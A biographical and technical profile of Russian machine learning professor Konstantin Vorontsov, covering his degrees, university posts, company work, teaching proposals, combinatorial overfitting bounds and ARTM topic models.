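# Konstantin Vorontsov: career, research and public views of a Russian machine learning professor

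## Education, degrees and university posts

Konstantin Vorontsov (born 1971) is a Russian mathematician who works on automatic text analysis and machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn rules from examples. He has spent his academic career in and around Moscow, at Moscow State University (MSU), the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and the Computing Centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences (RAS).

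### Russian degrees and titles

Russia awards two advanced research degrees, each requiring a dissertation. The first, Candidate of Sciences, is roughly equivalent to a PhD. Candidates usually complete about three years of postgraduate study after a first university degree, then defend a dissertation before a council of specialists. Many researchers stop there, but others write a second, larger dissertation, often a decade or more later, for the degree of Doctor of Sciences. This higher degree has no real counterpart in the English-speaking world (the German habilitation comes closest), and English pages tend to blur the difference between the two. Yandex School of Data Analysis' *Konstantin Vorontsov*, an undated staff profile, lists his degree as "PhD", although he holds the higher one. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Konstantin Vyacheslavovich Vorontsov*, an entry in a database of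 who supervised whom, lists the two degrees separately as "Ph.D." and "D.Sc."

At a university, a professor holds a post one step above associate professor (*dotsent* in Russian), whereas "Professor of the RAS" is an honorary title unrelated to a university chair. The Academy created the title on 29 September 2015 for Doctors of Sciences no older than 50 with achievements of national and international standing, and 497 people received it in the first round, according to *53 доктора наук из Академгородка стали профессорами РАН* (2016), a news item about the laureates from Novosibirsk. The title does not confer membership in the Academy, which elects both its corresponding members and its full members.

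### MIPT, the Computing Centre and two dissertations

Vorontsov graduated from MIPT in 1994 as an "engineer-mathematician" and finished his postgraduate study at the Computing Centre in 1997, according to his undated profile at MSU's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. The profile also shows that he had a programming job from 1993 to 1997, while finishing his degree and doing his postgraduate study, and was working at a Moscow currency exchange when he defended his candidate's dissertation in 1999. He defended his doctoral dissertation in 2010. Both defences took place at the Computing Centre, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Konstantin Rudakov as his adviser for both dissertations.

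The first dissertation belongs to what Russian mathematicians call the algebraic approach to recognition, which Yuri Zhuravlev developed at the Computing Centre in the 1970s. "Recognition" here means sorting objects into classes, such as sorting patients into ill and healthy from their test results. Zhuravlev's idea was to combine several mediocre rules, each of which gives every patient a score and then uses a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. He combined the scores before applying a threshold, because one can add, multiply and rescale scores but can do much less with verdicts. In an example with four patients, the first two are ill, the last two are healthy, and a score above zero means "ill". One rule gives the scores 3, −1, −2, −2 and so misses the second patient. Another gives −1, 2, −3, 1 and gets the first and fourth wrong. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2, 1, −5, −1,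 which is right for all four. When addition is not enough, one can use products of scores or, more generally, polynomials in them. Zhuravlev and his pupils proved that under fairly mild conditions some such combination makes no errors on the known examples.

Even when a faultless combination is known to exist, it still has to be built from a manageable number of rules. In the algebraic approach, a basis is a set of rules rich enough to yield a faultless combination, and a *local* basis need only do so for one problem rather than a whole family of problems. Vorontsov studied local bases in his 1999 dissertation, "Local bases in the algebraic approach to the problem of recognition". That year he also won a medal and an award for young scientists in a competition marking the Academy's 275th anniversary, for joint work with E. V. Naryzhny on expert and algebraic methods of building AI systems.

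In the toy example above, the rule was right about all four patients, but the doctor already knew their conditions, so this proves little about a fifth patient. A rule tuned until it fits every known case may do worse on new ones, which specialists call overfitting. Vorontsov's doctoral dissertation, "Combinatorial theory of the reliability of learning from examples", examined how far such a rule can be trusted on new cases. He received the degree eleven years after his earlier one, for which he had worked on making rules fit the examples.

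Besides his role in the two dissertations, Rudakov was a part-time professor in the MSU department that Vorontsov would later head, according to a notice by MSU's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics on Rudakov's election as a full member of the Academy. One of the two MIPT departments that Vorontsov came to head is now named after Rudakov.

### Posts and their dates

Vorontsov has usually held several academic posts at once, which is common in Russia, and he worked for companies at the same time. The table shows what the dated evidence supports. "By August 2024" means that he held the post then and may have started some years earlier.

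| Institution | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing Centre (since 2015 part of the Federal Research Center "Computer Science and Control") | Researcher, then senior researcher | From 2001 |
| | Chief researcher | By August 2024 |
| MIPT, Department of Intelligent Systems | Associate professor | From 2004 |
| | Deputy head | Until 2013 |
| | Professor | From 2013 |
| | Head | By August 2024 |
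| MIPT, Machine Intelligence Laboratory | Head | At some time after January 2016 |
| MIPT, Department of Machine Learning and Digital Humanities | Head | By August 2024 |
| MSU, Department of Mathematical Methods of Forecasting | Associate professor | From 2007 |
| | Head | By August 2024 |
| MSU Institute of AI, Laboratory of Machine Learning and Semantic Analysis | Head | By August 2024 |
| Higher School of Economics (HSE), Moscow | Professor | From 2011 |

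The starting years, from 2001 to 2013, come from the MSU faculty profile. The 2024 headships are self-reported. In *О преподавании искусственного интеллекта и машинного обучения* ("On teaching artificial intelligence and machine learning"), slides for an education forum in the Tyumen region on 21 August 2024, Vorontsov (2024) introduced himself as head of one MSU laboratory, one MSU department and two MIPT departments, and as chief researcher at the Academy's centre. His title slide is good evidence of the posts he held that day, but it doesn't show when he took them up, and he named no predecessors.

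HSE made Vorontsov a professor in 2011, the year after his doctorate, and MIPT did so in 2013, while at MSU he remained an associate professor. This is why some older pages call him "professor" and "associate professor" in the same sentence, and both titles were correct at the time. For example, the Yandex School of Data Analysis profile lists him as an associate professor in the MSU department, a professor (not the head) in MIPT's Department of Intelligent Systems, and head of MIPT's Machine Intelligence Laboratory. It also lists him as a Professor of the RAS, a title he received in January 2016, so the page was last updated then or later. If whoever added that title also checked the others, he became head of both departments between early 2016 and August 2024.

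There is only a hint of when Vorontsov took charge of the MSU laboratory. On 23 November 2021 he spoke to the Presidium, the Academy's governing board, on AI and the security of the information space. *Технологии искусственного интеллекта и безопасность информационного пространства* (Vorontsov, 2021) lists his affiliations on the title slide as MSU, MIPT and the Federal Research Center, without ranks, and gives an e-mail address at MIPT. His 2024 title slide gives an address at the MSU Institute of AI. He may have taken charge of the laboratory between the two talks, but people change their e-mail addresses for many reasons. Neither slide lists HSE, so his professorship there may have lapsed by 2021, or he may have left a secondary post off a crowded slide.

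The honorary title is the only step in these years with an exact date. The Academy's Division of Mathematical Sciences nominated its candidates on 7 December 2015, and the Presidium confirmed them on 19 January 2016, when Vorontsov was 44, in a decree that lists 43 people, including him (RAS, 2016). The decree lists him under the Federal Research Center rather than any of his universities. Three others on the list, Arutyun Avetisyan, Tikhon Moiseev and Yuri Vasilevsky, were elected corresponding members of the Academy later in 2016. Vorontsov's slides from 2021 and 2024 include the honorary title but no grade of membership.

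Seventeen students have defended candidate's dissertations under Vorontsov's supervision, according to *Konstantin Vorontsov*, a short undated biography from the Department of Intelligent Systems. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only two, Ilya Tolstikhin (2014) and Nikita Zhivotovskiy (2018). The larger figure is more believable because the Project relies on submissions and its entries for Russian mathematicians are often incomplete.

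The latest dated list of Vorontsov's posts is from August 2024, which makes it more than two years old as of December 2026. It is the best available guide to which posts he still holds, and it clearly supersedes the profiles that list him as an associate professor at MSU. But it doesn't show who heads a given department today, and anyone quoting it should include the date. MSU has also reorganized its work on AI since then.

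### How AI is organised at MSU

Vorontsov held two posts at MSU in 2024. One was in the Department of Mathematical Methods of Forecasting, which is part of the Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics, a large teaching faculty dating from Soviet times. The other was in a laboratory at the MSU Institute of AI, a newer research body, that works on machine learning and the analysis of meaning in texts.

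The institute's director is Katerina Tikhonova. In *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*, the independent Russian outlet T-invariant identifies her as a daughter of President Vladimir Putin and argues that she now oversees a significant part of the country's AI education, research and development. It also says that the Kremlin has long wanted to bring the field into a single system, and that it entrusts control of it to very few people. These claims describe the setting in which the institute's laboratory heads work, but are not evidence about any individual's work or opinions.

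Alongside the institute, MSU has an AI research centre led by Grigory Bokov. In June 2025 it was among the winners in the third round of a government competition for such centres. It is working on tools against "hallucinations", the invented facts that chatbots sometimes produce, so that banks, businesses and public services can use language models safely. Bokov described the project in www1.ru's *Во имя безопасности* (2025). HSE and MIPT also won places in that round, according to HSE's page *AI Research Centre*, so the winners included all three universities where Vorontsov has taught.

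The third body is a faculty of AI for training students. Viktor Sadovnichy, the rector of MSU, announced it at the start of September 2025. According to the university's press service, cited in ForkLog's *Moscow State University Establishes AI Faculty* (2025), the faculty would join the research centre, the institute and a fund named Intellect in "a single system" and take its first students the following year. Volnoe Delo, the foundation of the industrialist Oleg Deripaska, provided money. By April 2026 the faculty was fitting out laboratories and assembling a fleet of robot dogs, androids and drones, according to its deputy dean for research, Anton Konushin, in a TASS report cited by www1.ru's *A park of androids and robot dogs will appear* (2026). Bachelor's and master's courses were to open that year. The faculty is not on Vorontsov's list of posts, but the list is a year older than the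 faculty, so he may have taken on work there since.

In autumn 2026 the three bodies still had separate heads and had not quite become a single system. In late October Sadovnichy signed an order creating a coordinating council on AI, as Nikolaev (2026) reported on 18 November in *В МГУ появился Координационный совет по искусственному интеллекту*. The council is to agree a common policy for the university and see that its units carry it out. It will propose priorities for research, technology and teaching, and coordinate the units' dealings with outside customers and industrial partners, including by pooling information about joint projects. It is also to draw students and young researchers into AI projects and help them stay at MSU after they finish their studies. Finally, it will write recommendations on the legal, ethical, financial and reputational aspects of the university's AI work.

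Tikhonova chairs the council. Its permanent members include Ivan Oseledets, who heads the faculty of AI and, like Vorontsov, is a Professor of the RAS, and Bokov, who represents the research centre. Nikolaev names only these three people but does not present them as the full membership, so it is unclear whether Vorontsov has a seat. The council's decisions may affect his work either way, since its remit covers AI in every unit of the university, including the older faculties.

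## Work for companies and the teaching of machine learning

Vorontsov started earning money by repairing computers as a second-year student at MIPT. From 1993 to 1997 he worked as a programmer at the Russian health ministry's toxicology information centre, according to his MSU faculty profile. He may have worked on databases of poisons, but this is a guess, since the only evidence of what he did there is his job title.

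Vorontsov next worked as an "expert" at the Moscow Interbank Currency Exchange (MICEX), where banks and companies traded currency. *Konstantin Vorontsov, scientist*, a profile in the magazine Russian Life from when he was 29, calls him a broker, but his duties sound more like an analyst's. He monitored the computer system that tracked currency trading, and he had started to write a trading simulator for people who wanted to learn to invest. He told the magazine that Russians were "almost totally illiterate" about stocks. It is unclear whether he finished the simulator. He did his research at the Computing Centre in his off hours, and he liked the exchange because he could try out his theoretical work there.

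The tracking system may have come from his own teachers. Zhuravlev and Rudakov's team began working with the exchange in 1996, a year before Vorontsov joined it, according to RUSSOFT's *The Cassandra Algorithm* (2003). More than 3,000 computers across the country were then trading through the exchange's network. Its organisers could see prices but could not easily tell who was moving them, or whether anyone was trading on inside information. The team used records of who sold what, when and for how much to describe each trader by about 150 features of behaviour. The program then compared each pair of traders on these features and grouped similar ones together, so that unusual traders stood out. Vorontsov's job may well have been to look after this system from the exchange's side, though neither article makes the connection.

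### Forecsys

Specialists from the Computing Centre founded the company Forecsys in 2000 to sell the methods of Zhuravlev's school, and Vorontsov became its deputy scientific director in 2001. Its early customers wanted much the same thing as the exchange. A supermarket, for example, can treat two products as close when the same people buy them, and two shoppers as close when they buy similar products. It can then rearrange its shelves to suit the resulting groups. RUSSOFT also describes an analysis of visits to a large Russian internet portal, in which readers of news sites very rarely visited other kinds of site.

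Forecsys became a small incubator, which turned its successful lines of work into separate companies. The best-described case is GoodsForecast. In 2004 Forecsys took on a project to forecast demand for the supermarket chain Perekrestok, and later added production planning. It decided in 2012 to spin the business off, and GoodsForecast has been a separate legal entity since 2013, as its business development director, Sergey Kotik, explained in an interview for Kama Flow's *GoodsForecast*. (Kama Flow invested in the company in 2022.)

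A Forecsys sales presentation from the late 2010s lists several other products. Antirutina estimates the market price of government purchases and looks for collusion between bidders. Check4Trick, which has a similar purpose to the MICEX work, runs on a broker's own servers and flags clients who may be manipulating prices or trading on inside information. Forecsys also offered to predict which customers were about to leave a business. One slide gives the example of a firm with 50,000 customers that loses 15% of them a year. Winning a new customer costs $100 and keeping an old one costs $40, so replacing the 7,500 who leave costs $450,000 more than keeping them. The calculation assumes that the firm could have kept all of them.

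The product best known to Russian students is Antiplagiat, a program that checks dissertations, papers and coursework for copied passages. The Forecsys presentation lists it among the group's companies. *Антиплагиат* (2026), a company description, says that Antiplagiat was founded in 2005 and now also looks for signs of AI-generated text. Vorontsov was therefore a senior scientist at Forecsys when Antiplagiat began, and text analysis later became one of his main subjects, but there is no direct evidence that he helped to build the program.

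The RUSSOFT article quotes Rudakov, the general director Alexander Cherepnin, and Yury Chekhovich, a deputy general director who helped create the MICEX system. Neither that article, the sales presentation nor Kotik's interview mentions Vorontsov. Only his job title is on record for Forecsys, as for the toxicology centre.

It is also unclear whether he still has the job. The MSU profile lists him at Forecsys "to the present", but the page is undated. It mentions a 2015 reorganisation of the Computing Centre, so someone edited it in that year or later, and he was probably still at the company then. His title slide from August 2024 leaves out Forecsys, but it lists only academic posts, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has left.

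### Diagnosis from electrocardiograms

Vorontsov's best-documented medical work examines a method developed by Vyacheslav Uspenskiy of the Kirov Military Medical Academy's Moscow branch. Uspenskiy believes that the heart varies its beats much as a radio transmitter varies its signal, and that an electrocardiogram (ECG) therefore carries information about diseases of other organs. This goes much further than the usual claim that an ECG shows what is wrong with the heart.

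Uspenskiy (2021), in *Инновационная технология информационного анализа электрокардиосигналов* ("An innovative technology for the information analysis of ECG signals"), turns the recording into a kind of text. For each of 600 heartbeats, he records the height of the main peak, the time to the next peak, and an angle calculated from the ratio of height to time. He then notes whether each rose or fell since the previous beat. Only six of the eight combinations are possible, because the ratio must rise when the height rises and the time falls, and must fall in the opposite case. He labels the six combinations A to F.

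Uspenskiy then slides a three-letter window along the text, one letter at a time, and counts each of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible triples. To find the "code" of a disease, he takes the triples that occur in every patient in a group known to have it and removes those that occur in every healthy person. He diagnoses the disease in a new patient if their ECG contains all the remaining triples.

In 2013–2014 a group of mathematicians from the Computing Centre and MIPT, led by Vorontsov, examined the method. According to Uspenskiy, they found statistical support for the idea that it can diagnose many internal diseases, and confirmed that it had high sensitivity (it detects most people who are ill) and high specificity (it clears most of those who are not). He gives no figures from their work and refers readers to a monograph. His own figure for the specificity of the codes is more than 90%.

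Vorontsov was a sensible choice of examiner because the method is prone to overfitting, which was the subject of his doctorate. With 216 triples and a small group of patients, some triples will appear in every patient by chance. But the account of his group's findings comes from the method's inventor, who holds patents on it, and without the numbers it is hard to know how much weight to give that account.

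Uspenskiy's other evidence is weaker. He followed 53 people who had the code of a disease but no other sign of it, and who refused preventive treatment because they distrusted the method. He reports that the diseases developed over two to eight years. Of 256 similar people who accepted treatment, 217 avoided the final stage of the disease over ten years. Treatment was not randomly assigned, and he describes no comparison group of people without the codes. He can also count a wrong diagnosis as an early one.

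### Courses and MachineLearning.ru

Vorontsov's main course is a year-long introduction to machine learning, which he has taught at MIPT, MSU and the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a school run by Russia's largest search company. The MSU profile also lists a year-long course on statistical learning theory and one-semester courses on applied statistics and topic models, all for MSU and MIPT students, as well as an MSU seminar on data analysis for business. The Yandex School of Data Analysis describes him as its lecturer in machine learning and as a professor in HSE's computer science faculty, which it labels with the Yandex name. His known ties to Yandex are all through teaching, and there is no sign that he worked on its products.

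He reached a wider public through "Introduction to Machine Learning", a seven-week Russian-language course for HSE on Coursera. The Yandex profile lists him as its author, but HSE's syllabus also lists Evgeny Sokolov. The course starts with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, then covers linear methods, combinations of algorithms, neural networks and clustering, and ends with a week on applied problems. Students needed to know what derivatives, vectors and matrices are and how to program a little, preferably in Python. To finish, they had to pass tests and practical exercises and complete a project on an applied problem. One use of data analysis mentioned in the syllabus is assessing the state of the liver from a cardiogram, the kind of diagnosis Uspenskiy had proposed.

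Vorontsov is also one of the creators and administrators of MachineLearning.ru, a Russian-language wiki where lecturers and students post course materials and reports. The syllabus and profiles don't give enrolment figures for the Coursera course or visitor numbers for the site, so it is hard to judge how many people he has taught outside the lecture hall.

Vorontsov's colleague Vadim Strijov started the course "My First Scientific Paper" in 2011, in the MIPT department that Vorontsov later headed. More than 600 students have taken it, and about half of their papers are published. Each student gets a separate problem and works with the person who set it and owns the data, and with a consultant, often an older student, who can spare about four hours a week. Vorontsov described the course with evident approval in his August 2024 slides for the education forum in Tyumen, then discussed how hard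 it would be to do anything like it for a whole country.

### Twenty problems for every student

Vorontsov estimated that by 2030 the economy would need about 20,000 new AI specialists a year, but gave no source for the figure. If each student took four hours of a consultant's time a week, that many students would require 80,000 hours a week, or full-time work for 2,000 people. In his conclusions he spoke of hundreds of thousands of specialists in all, with about 20 engineers for every mathematician, and of millions of competent users.

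His proposals rest on his working hypotheses that people learn AI best from real cases and that a future specialist should solve about 20 of them, from different parts of the economy, before finishing their studies. Each should matter to society or the economy and preferably have an actual Russian customer. Hardly any teachers have solved or taught close to 20 such problems themselves, so he wants them to pool their problems in a national depository. He called it a mutual aid fund and also an *obshchak*, criminal slang for a gang's common purse.

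Before a problem can go into such a collection, someone has to state it properly. Vorontsov says a task needs its "DNA" (ДНК in Russian), which he reads as *dano, naiti, kriterii*: what is given, what to find, and the criterion for judging the answer. He explained this to the forum with a problem schoolchildren can follow, recognising the language of a text, and used translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as data.

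Search engines and translation programs both need a rule that identifies the language of a new text. The rule is derived from a set of texts whose languages are known. A natural criterion is the share of mistakes it makes on texts that were not used to derive it. Vorontsov insisted on keeping such texts separate, because otherwise the test is "not honest".

The rule can work with sequences of three letters. The word "nation" contains *nat*, *ati*, *tio* and *ion*. Each language has its own common triples, so Vorontsov listed the 20 most common in each of seven languages. One standard way to use such counts is to calculate how probable the triples in a text would be in each language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *the* makes up 2% of triples in English and 0.01% in French, while *ent* makes up 0.5% in English and 1.5% in French. A short text contains *the* once and *ent* twice. If one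 treats the triples as independent, the English score is 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.005, and the French score is 0.0001 × 0.015 × 0.015. The English score is about 22 times higher, even though two of the three triples are more common in French.

This doesn't require the computer to know grammar, or even require a language. Vorontsov remarked that a method that succeeds on one problem may work on another, and gave ECGs as an example. Uspenskiy's method also counts triples of letters.

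The rule also shows why a request like "recognise the language" is too vague to be a task. It doesn't specify whether the texts are books or three-word search queries, or whether confusing Russian with Ukrainian is as bad as confusing Russian with Finnish. Two people could build very different programs and have no way to settle which was better. Forecsys had taken a similar approach in the data-analysis contests it sold to businesses, setting the criterion of success and preparing the data before inviting anyone to compete.

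### The essay-marking contest and the depository

Vorontsov argues that open data and open contests make AI advance in leaps. His examples include the Netflix Prize (2006–2009), which offered a million dollars for better film recommendations, and ImageNet, which gave researchers 15 million images in 22,000 classes on which to compare their programs. His Russian example is PRO//CHTENIE, a contest to find errors of meaning in school essays, which ran from December 2019 to June 2022. It was part of the Up Great series, which began in 2018 and had earlier challenged driverless cars to cover 50 km of wintry city roads in three hours, according to the organisers' April 2020 presentation.

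The essays came from Russia's school-leaving examination in Russian, literature, history, social studies and English. Russian and English each had a prize of 100 million roubles. Programs had to mark errors of 152 types and explain each one. In one example from Vorontsov's slides, a pupil credits the writer Dmitry Merezhkovsky with a remark by Anatole France. A spelling checker would miss the error, since only the name is wrong. In another example, the pupil states a thesis but never supports it.

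Setting the criterion for passing was the hard part, because teachers disagree about essays too. Up Great, the organiser, compared a program's marking with the experts' marking, and the experts' markings with one another. A program passed if it differed from the experts by less than they differed among themselves, which corresponded to a score of at least 100%. This is a clever way to set a standard where there is no single right answer. However, the test becomes easier the more the teachers disagree, and a program that passes has only matched the teachers' judgement, which may be flawed.

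The organisers announced the results of the first of three rounds on 19 December 2020, with awards in two categories, Grammar and Grammar.Eng. Vorontsov's slides give the contest's rules and prizes but not its final result. PRO//CHTENIE, as he presents it, is a good example of how to pose a difficult task, but it is weaker support for his claim about leaps because he does not show how much the programs improved.

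In the depository, each task would come with a popular introduction, lectures, further reading and links to related tasks. It would also have an open dataset, working code for a basic solution and a live contest, while teachers would get automatic tests and a community of experts to consult. Each task would end with a list of unsolved research questions that students could take up after finishing the exercise. Vorontsov compared this plan with existing platforms. The machine learning repository at the University of California, Irvine, has data but no contests or lessons. He said that the contest site Kaggle has no teaching material, although it does offer short free courses. The Russian platform ods.ai comes closest, with data, contests, courses and a community, but he found its coverage incomplete and its tasks too varied in format.

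To carry out the plan, someone would have to persuade companies to release data, clean the data, write the lessons and keep the contests running. Teachers who have never solved 20 real problems would struggle to do this in their spare time. Vorontsov also wanted schoolteachers to take part, and asked for Russian computing platforms that they could use. He named no host, budget or opening date for the depository in his slides, and there is no public sign that it has since opened.

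## Research on overfitting and topic models

Vorontsov's two main research subjects are overfitting and topic models. He developed a mathematical theory of overfitting in papers from about 2008 to 2010 and in his doctoral dissertation. Since about 2013 he has published mostly on topic models, judging by *Konstantin V. Vorontsov*, an online list of his publications.

### Counting the splits

Suppose a researcher has the records of ten patients and knows which of them are ill. The researcher uses five records to choose a classifier (a rule that sorts patients into ill and healthy) and the other five to test it. Vorontsov treats all 252 ways of splitting the records as equally likely and assumes nothing else about probability. *Tight Combinatorial Generalization Bounds for Threshold Conjunction Rules* (Vorontsov and Ivahnenko, 2011) defines the probability of overfitting as the share of splits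 on which the error rate in the test part exceeds the error rate in the training part "by ε or more".

In *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds*, Vorontsov (2011) declares infinite sets and limits "illegal". He works with a finite table that has a row for each object, a column for each classifier and a 1 wherever the classifier is wrong, so every probability is one count divided by another. Statisticians usually assume instead that data come from an unknown distribution, and many of their theorems describe what happens as the sample grows without limit.

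If ε = 0.4 and a classifier is wrong about two of the ten patients, the gap between its error rates reaches ε only when both errors fall in the test part. If one error falls in each part, the two rates are equal. For both errors to fall in the test part, all five training patients must come from the eight that the classifier gets right. There are 56 ways to pick five patients from eight, so the probability is 56/252, or about 0.22. The researcher had only one classifier to choose from, so the gap is due to chance in the split.

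Overfitting is more likely if the researcher has two such classifiers and keeps the one with fewer training errors. A classifier with both errors in the test part makes no training errors, so the researcher will pick either it or the other one, if that is equally misleading. The number of bad splits is therefore 56 + 56, minus the splits that are bad for both classifiers, which would otherwise be counted twice. If the classifiers are wrong about different patients, a split is bad for both only when all four errors fall in the test part, which happens in 6 splits. If they share one error, only three patients have to be in the test part, which happens in 21 splits.

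| Classifiers to choose from | Bad splits out of 252 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One, with two errors | 56 | 0.22 |
| Two, sharing one error | 91 | 0.36 |
| Two, with no shared errors | 106 | 0.42 |
| Union bound for any two | 112 | 0.44 |

The union bound in the last row is the usual shortcut, which adds up the separate probabilities and ignores their overlap. The resulting error is small here, but for a thousand copies of the same classifier the bound is 222, while the true probability is still 0.22. Real sets of classifiers contain many near-copies, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes the classification of at most one object.

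The union bound also doesn't account for how rarely anyone would choose a bad classifier. Suppose the second classifier makes the same two errors as the first and four more. By itself it would overfit on 66 splits. But it can tie with the first in training only if all four extra errors fall in the test part, which happens on 6 splits. The correct total is at most 62, while the union bound gives 122. Vorontsov calls this effect "splitting", and the effect of near-copies "similarity" or "connectivity".

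His splitting and connectivity bound takes account of both. For each classifier, he finds q objects that must be in the training part and r that must be in the test part for the learner to choose it. Each of the q objects is the one extra error made by a neighbouring classifier. If that object were in the test part, the neighbour would tie in training and do worse in the test, and Vorontsov assumes a pessimistic learner that always picks the worst of the tied classifiers. The r objects are ones that the classifier gets wrong and a better classifier gets right. With q = r = 2 in the hospital example, only six patients could be in either part, so the learner can choose that classifier on at most 20 of the 252 splits.

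Others had used similarity before him, and his slides cite work on it by Sill (1995) and Bax (1997). His contribution was to combine the two effects and find exact answers where earlier theorists had only upper limits. Vorontsov (2010), in *Exact combinatorial bounds on the probability of overfitting for empirical risk minimization*, gives three general methods for doing this and applies them to six simple sets of classifiers, including a pair like the one above.

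### Tests and limits of the theory

Vorontsov and Ivahnenko applied the bound to rules of the form "age above one threshold and blood pressure below another". Programs that build such rules choose thresholds to fit the training data, and the usual ways of scoring a rule ignore the overfitting this causes. They used the bound to estimate how each rule would perform on new cases, and scored the rule on that estimate. On each of six public datasets of 40 to 690 objects, the correction lowered the test error of two methods, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The better of the two corrected methods ranked first among 11 programs on two of the datasets, but older programs beat it on the other four. The slides give no error margins for these small gains.

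Shaura Ishkina later examined the bound in a candidate's dissertation that Vorontsov supervised, *Комбинаторные оценки переобучения пороговых решающих правил* ("Combinatorial estimates of the overfitting of threshold decision rules", 2025). She points out that the bound is exact for a single threshold only if some position of the threshold makes no errors, which hardly ever happens in real data. She worked out how to calculate the exact answer in the general case and used it to check the known bounds, a comparison that also appears in Ishkina and Vorontsov's *Sharpness estimation of combinatorial generalization ability bounds for threshold decision rules* (2021). Vorontsov's bound turned out to be too high, as did the classic one that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. According to earlier work she cites, the classic bound can be too high by 6 to 12 orders of magnitude.

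The computation needed for her exact method grows as the fifth power of the number of objects, so doubling the data multiplies it by 32. She therefore trained a small neural network to predict the result, with an average error of 2.8%, which reduces the growth to the square of the number of objects. She also used the exact values to build a decision tree that selects pairs of oil wells for tracer tests, and got a statistically significant improvement on new cases. The summary of her dissertation, dated 2026, lists Vorontsov as a head of department at MSU, and is more recent evidence of that post than his August 2024 slides.

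The theory is of little use for large neural networks, and computing time is only part of the reason. A large network can fit almost any set of labels. In the extreme case, a set of classifiers contains all 1,024 possible patterns of error on ten patients. On any split, one classifier gets all five training patients right and all five test patients wrong, and the pessimistic learner picks it. The probability of overfitting is then 1, which is correct but unhelpful, because networks that can fit almost anything often do well on new cases. Explaining this requires knowing which of the many tied classifiers training tends to find, and the table of errors doesn't contain that information. The theory is also hard to apply to chatbots, because a table of ones and zeros is a poor description of a page of text. Ishkina does mention an attempt to approximate the overfitting of neural networks with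 one of the simple sets.

### Topic models and ARTM

A topic model needs no labelled examples. It describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a distribution over words:

p(w|d) = Σ φ_wt θ_td

Here φ_wt is the probability of word w in topic t, θ_td is the share of topic t in document d, and the sum runs over the topics. Suppose "goal" makes up 2% of the words in a sports topic and 0.1% in a politics topic. In an article that is 70% sport and 30% politics, the word's expected share is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 1.4%.

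The program must find both tables, Φ (words in topics) and Θ (topics in documents), from the word counts alone, and many different pairs fit equally well. Suppose there are only two words, "match" and "vote", which make up 60% and 40% of one document and 30% and 70% of another. In one solution, the first topic consists entirely of "match" and the second entirely of "vote", and the documents mix them 60:40 and 30:70. In another, the first topic is 80% "match" and 20% "vote", and the second is 20% "match" and 80% "vote". If the first topic makes up two thirds of the first document and one sixth of the second, the word shares are the same as before. In matrix notation, ΦΘ = (ΦS)(S⁻¹Θ) for any invertible matrix S, and the new tables are also a solution as long as they contain valid probabilities.

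The counts cannot settle which solution is better, so someone has to say what good topics look like. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the best-known topic model, does this by assuming that the columns of both tables come from a particular family of distributions. Vorontsov and Potapenko (2015), in *Additive Regularization of Topic Models*, took a looser approach, which they call ARTM. In a Russian version from January 2014 they describe it as free of superfluous probabilistic assumptions. They write each requirement as a formula R_i, called a regulariser, give it a weight τ_i and add it to the usual measure of fit. The program then looks for the tables that maximise the total:

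Σ n_dw ln(Σ φ_wt θ_td) + Σ τ_i R_i(Φ, Θ)

The first sum runs over all documents and words, and n_dw is the number of times word w occurs in document d. The program starts from random tables, then repeats two steps.

1. It divides each word's occurrences among the topics in proportion to φ_wt θ_td. Suppose a document contains "bank" eight times and is currently estimated to be half about finance and half about rivers. If "bank" has a probability of 3% in the finance topic and 1% in the river topic, finance gets six of the occurrences and rivers two.
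2. It adds up these shares to get n_wt, the count of word w in topic t, and n_td, the count of topic t in document d. It then adds φ_wt ∂R/∂φ_wt to the first and θ_td ∂R/∂θ_td to the second, where R is the weighted sum of regularisers, replaces negative results with zero, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Each requirement therefore becomes a correction to the counts. The simplest is sparsing, which removes incidental words from a topic by subtracting a constant. If three words have counts of 10, 4 and 1 in a topic, their uncorrected probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Subtracting 2 from each count leaves 8, 2 and −1. The negative count is set to zero, so the probabilities become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Adding a constant has the opposite effect and suits "background" topics made of general vocabulary. Another regulariser, decorrelation, makes topics more distinct by subtracting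 more from a word's count in one topic when the word is more probable in the others.

Requirements are easy to combine in this way because their corrections are added together, but someone has to choose all the weights. The procedure also finds only a local maximum, so a different random start can produce different topics.

### BigARTM and its users

In 2015 Vorontsov and four co-authors announced BigARTM, a free program that carries out these steps in parallel on large collections. In their tests on Wikipedia, it was faster than two popular packages, Gensim and Vowpal Wabbit, and had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted the words in the texts better. It can also handle several kinds of data about a document at once, such as words in different languages. Vorontsov and his co-authors have since applied topic models to ethnic content online, bank-style transaction data and Twitter discussion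 of Ukraine.

The largest outside use on record is by source{d}, a company in Madrid. In *Topic modeling of public repositories at scale using names in source code*, Markovtsev and Kant (2017) set out to classify software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They treated each project as a document and the names of its variables and functions as the words. After they removed near-duplicate projects and rare names, the vocabulary was two million. They trained a model with 256 topics on a collection of, by their count, 13.6 million projects, and labelled the topics by hand. They chose ARTM because BigARTM had the most efficient parallel implementation in their own benchmarks, so their choice is better evidence for the software than for the quality of its topics.

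A group at ITMO University in St Petersburg has tried to automate the choice of weights. In *AutoTM 2.0* (2024), Khodorchenko, Butakov and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates training plans and keeps the best. A plan might smooth the background topics for six rounds, decorrelate for the next 28 and finish with two rounds of sparsing. On five collections, the new version scored 13% higher on average than the previous one on the group's own quality measure.

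### Better topics and neural competitors

In *Iterative Improvement of an Additively Regularized Topic Model*, Gorbulev, Alekseev and Vorontsov (2024) proposed ITAR, a method for improving a topic model over repeated training runs. Researchers who dislike some of a model's topics usually retrain it from scratch and lose the good ones too. ITAR instead sorts the topics after each run into good, bad and unremarkable. In the next run, one regulariser preserves the good topics, and others push the remaining topics away from the bad ones and the good ones already found.

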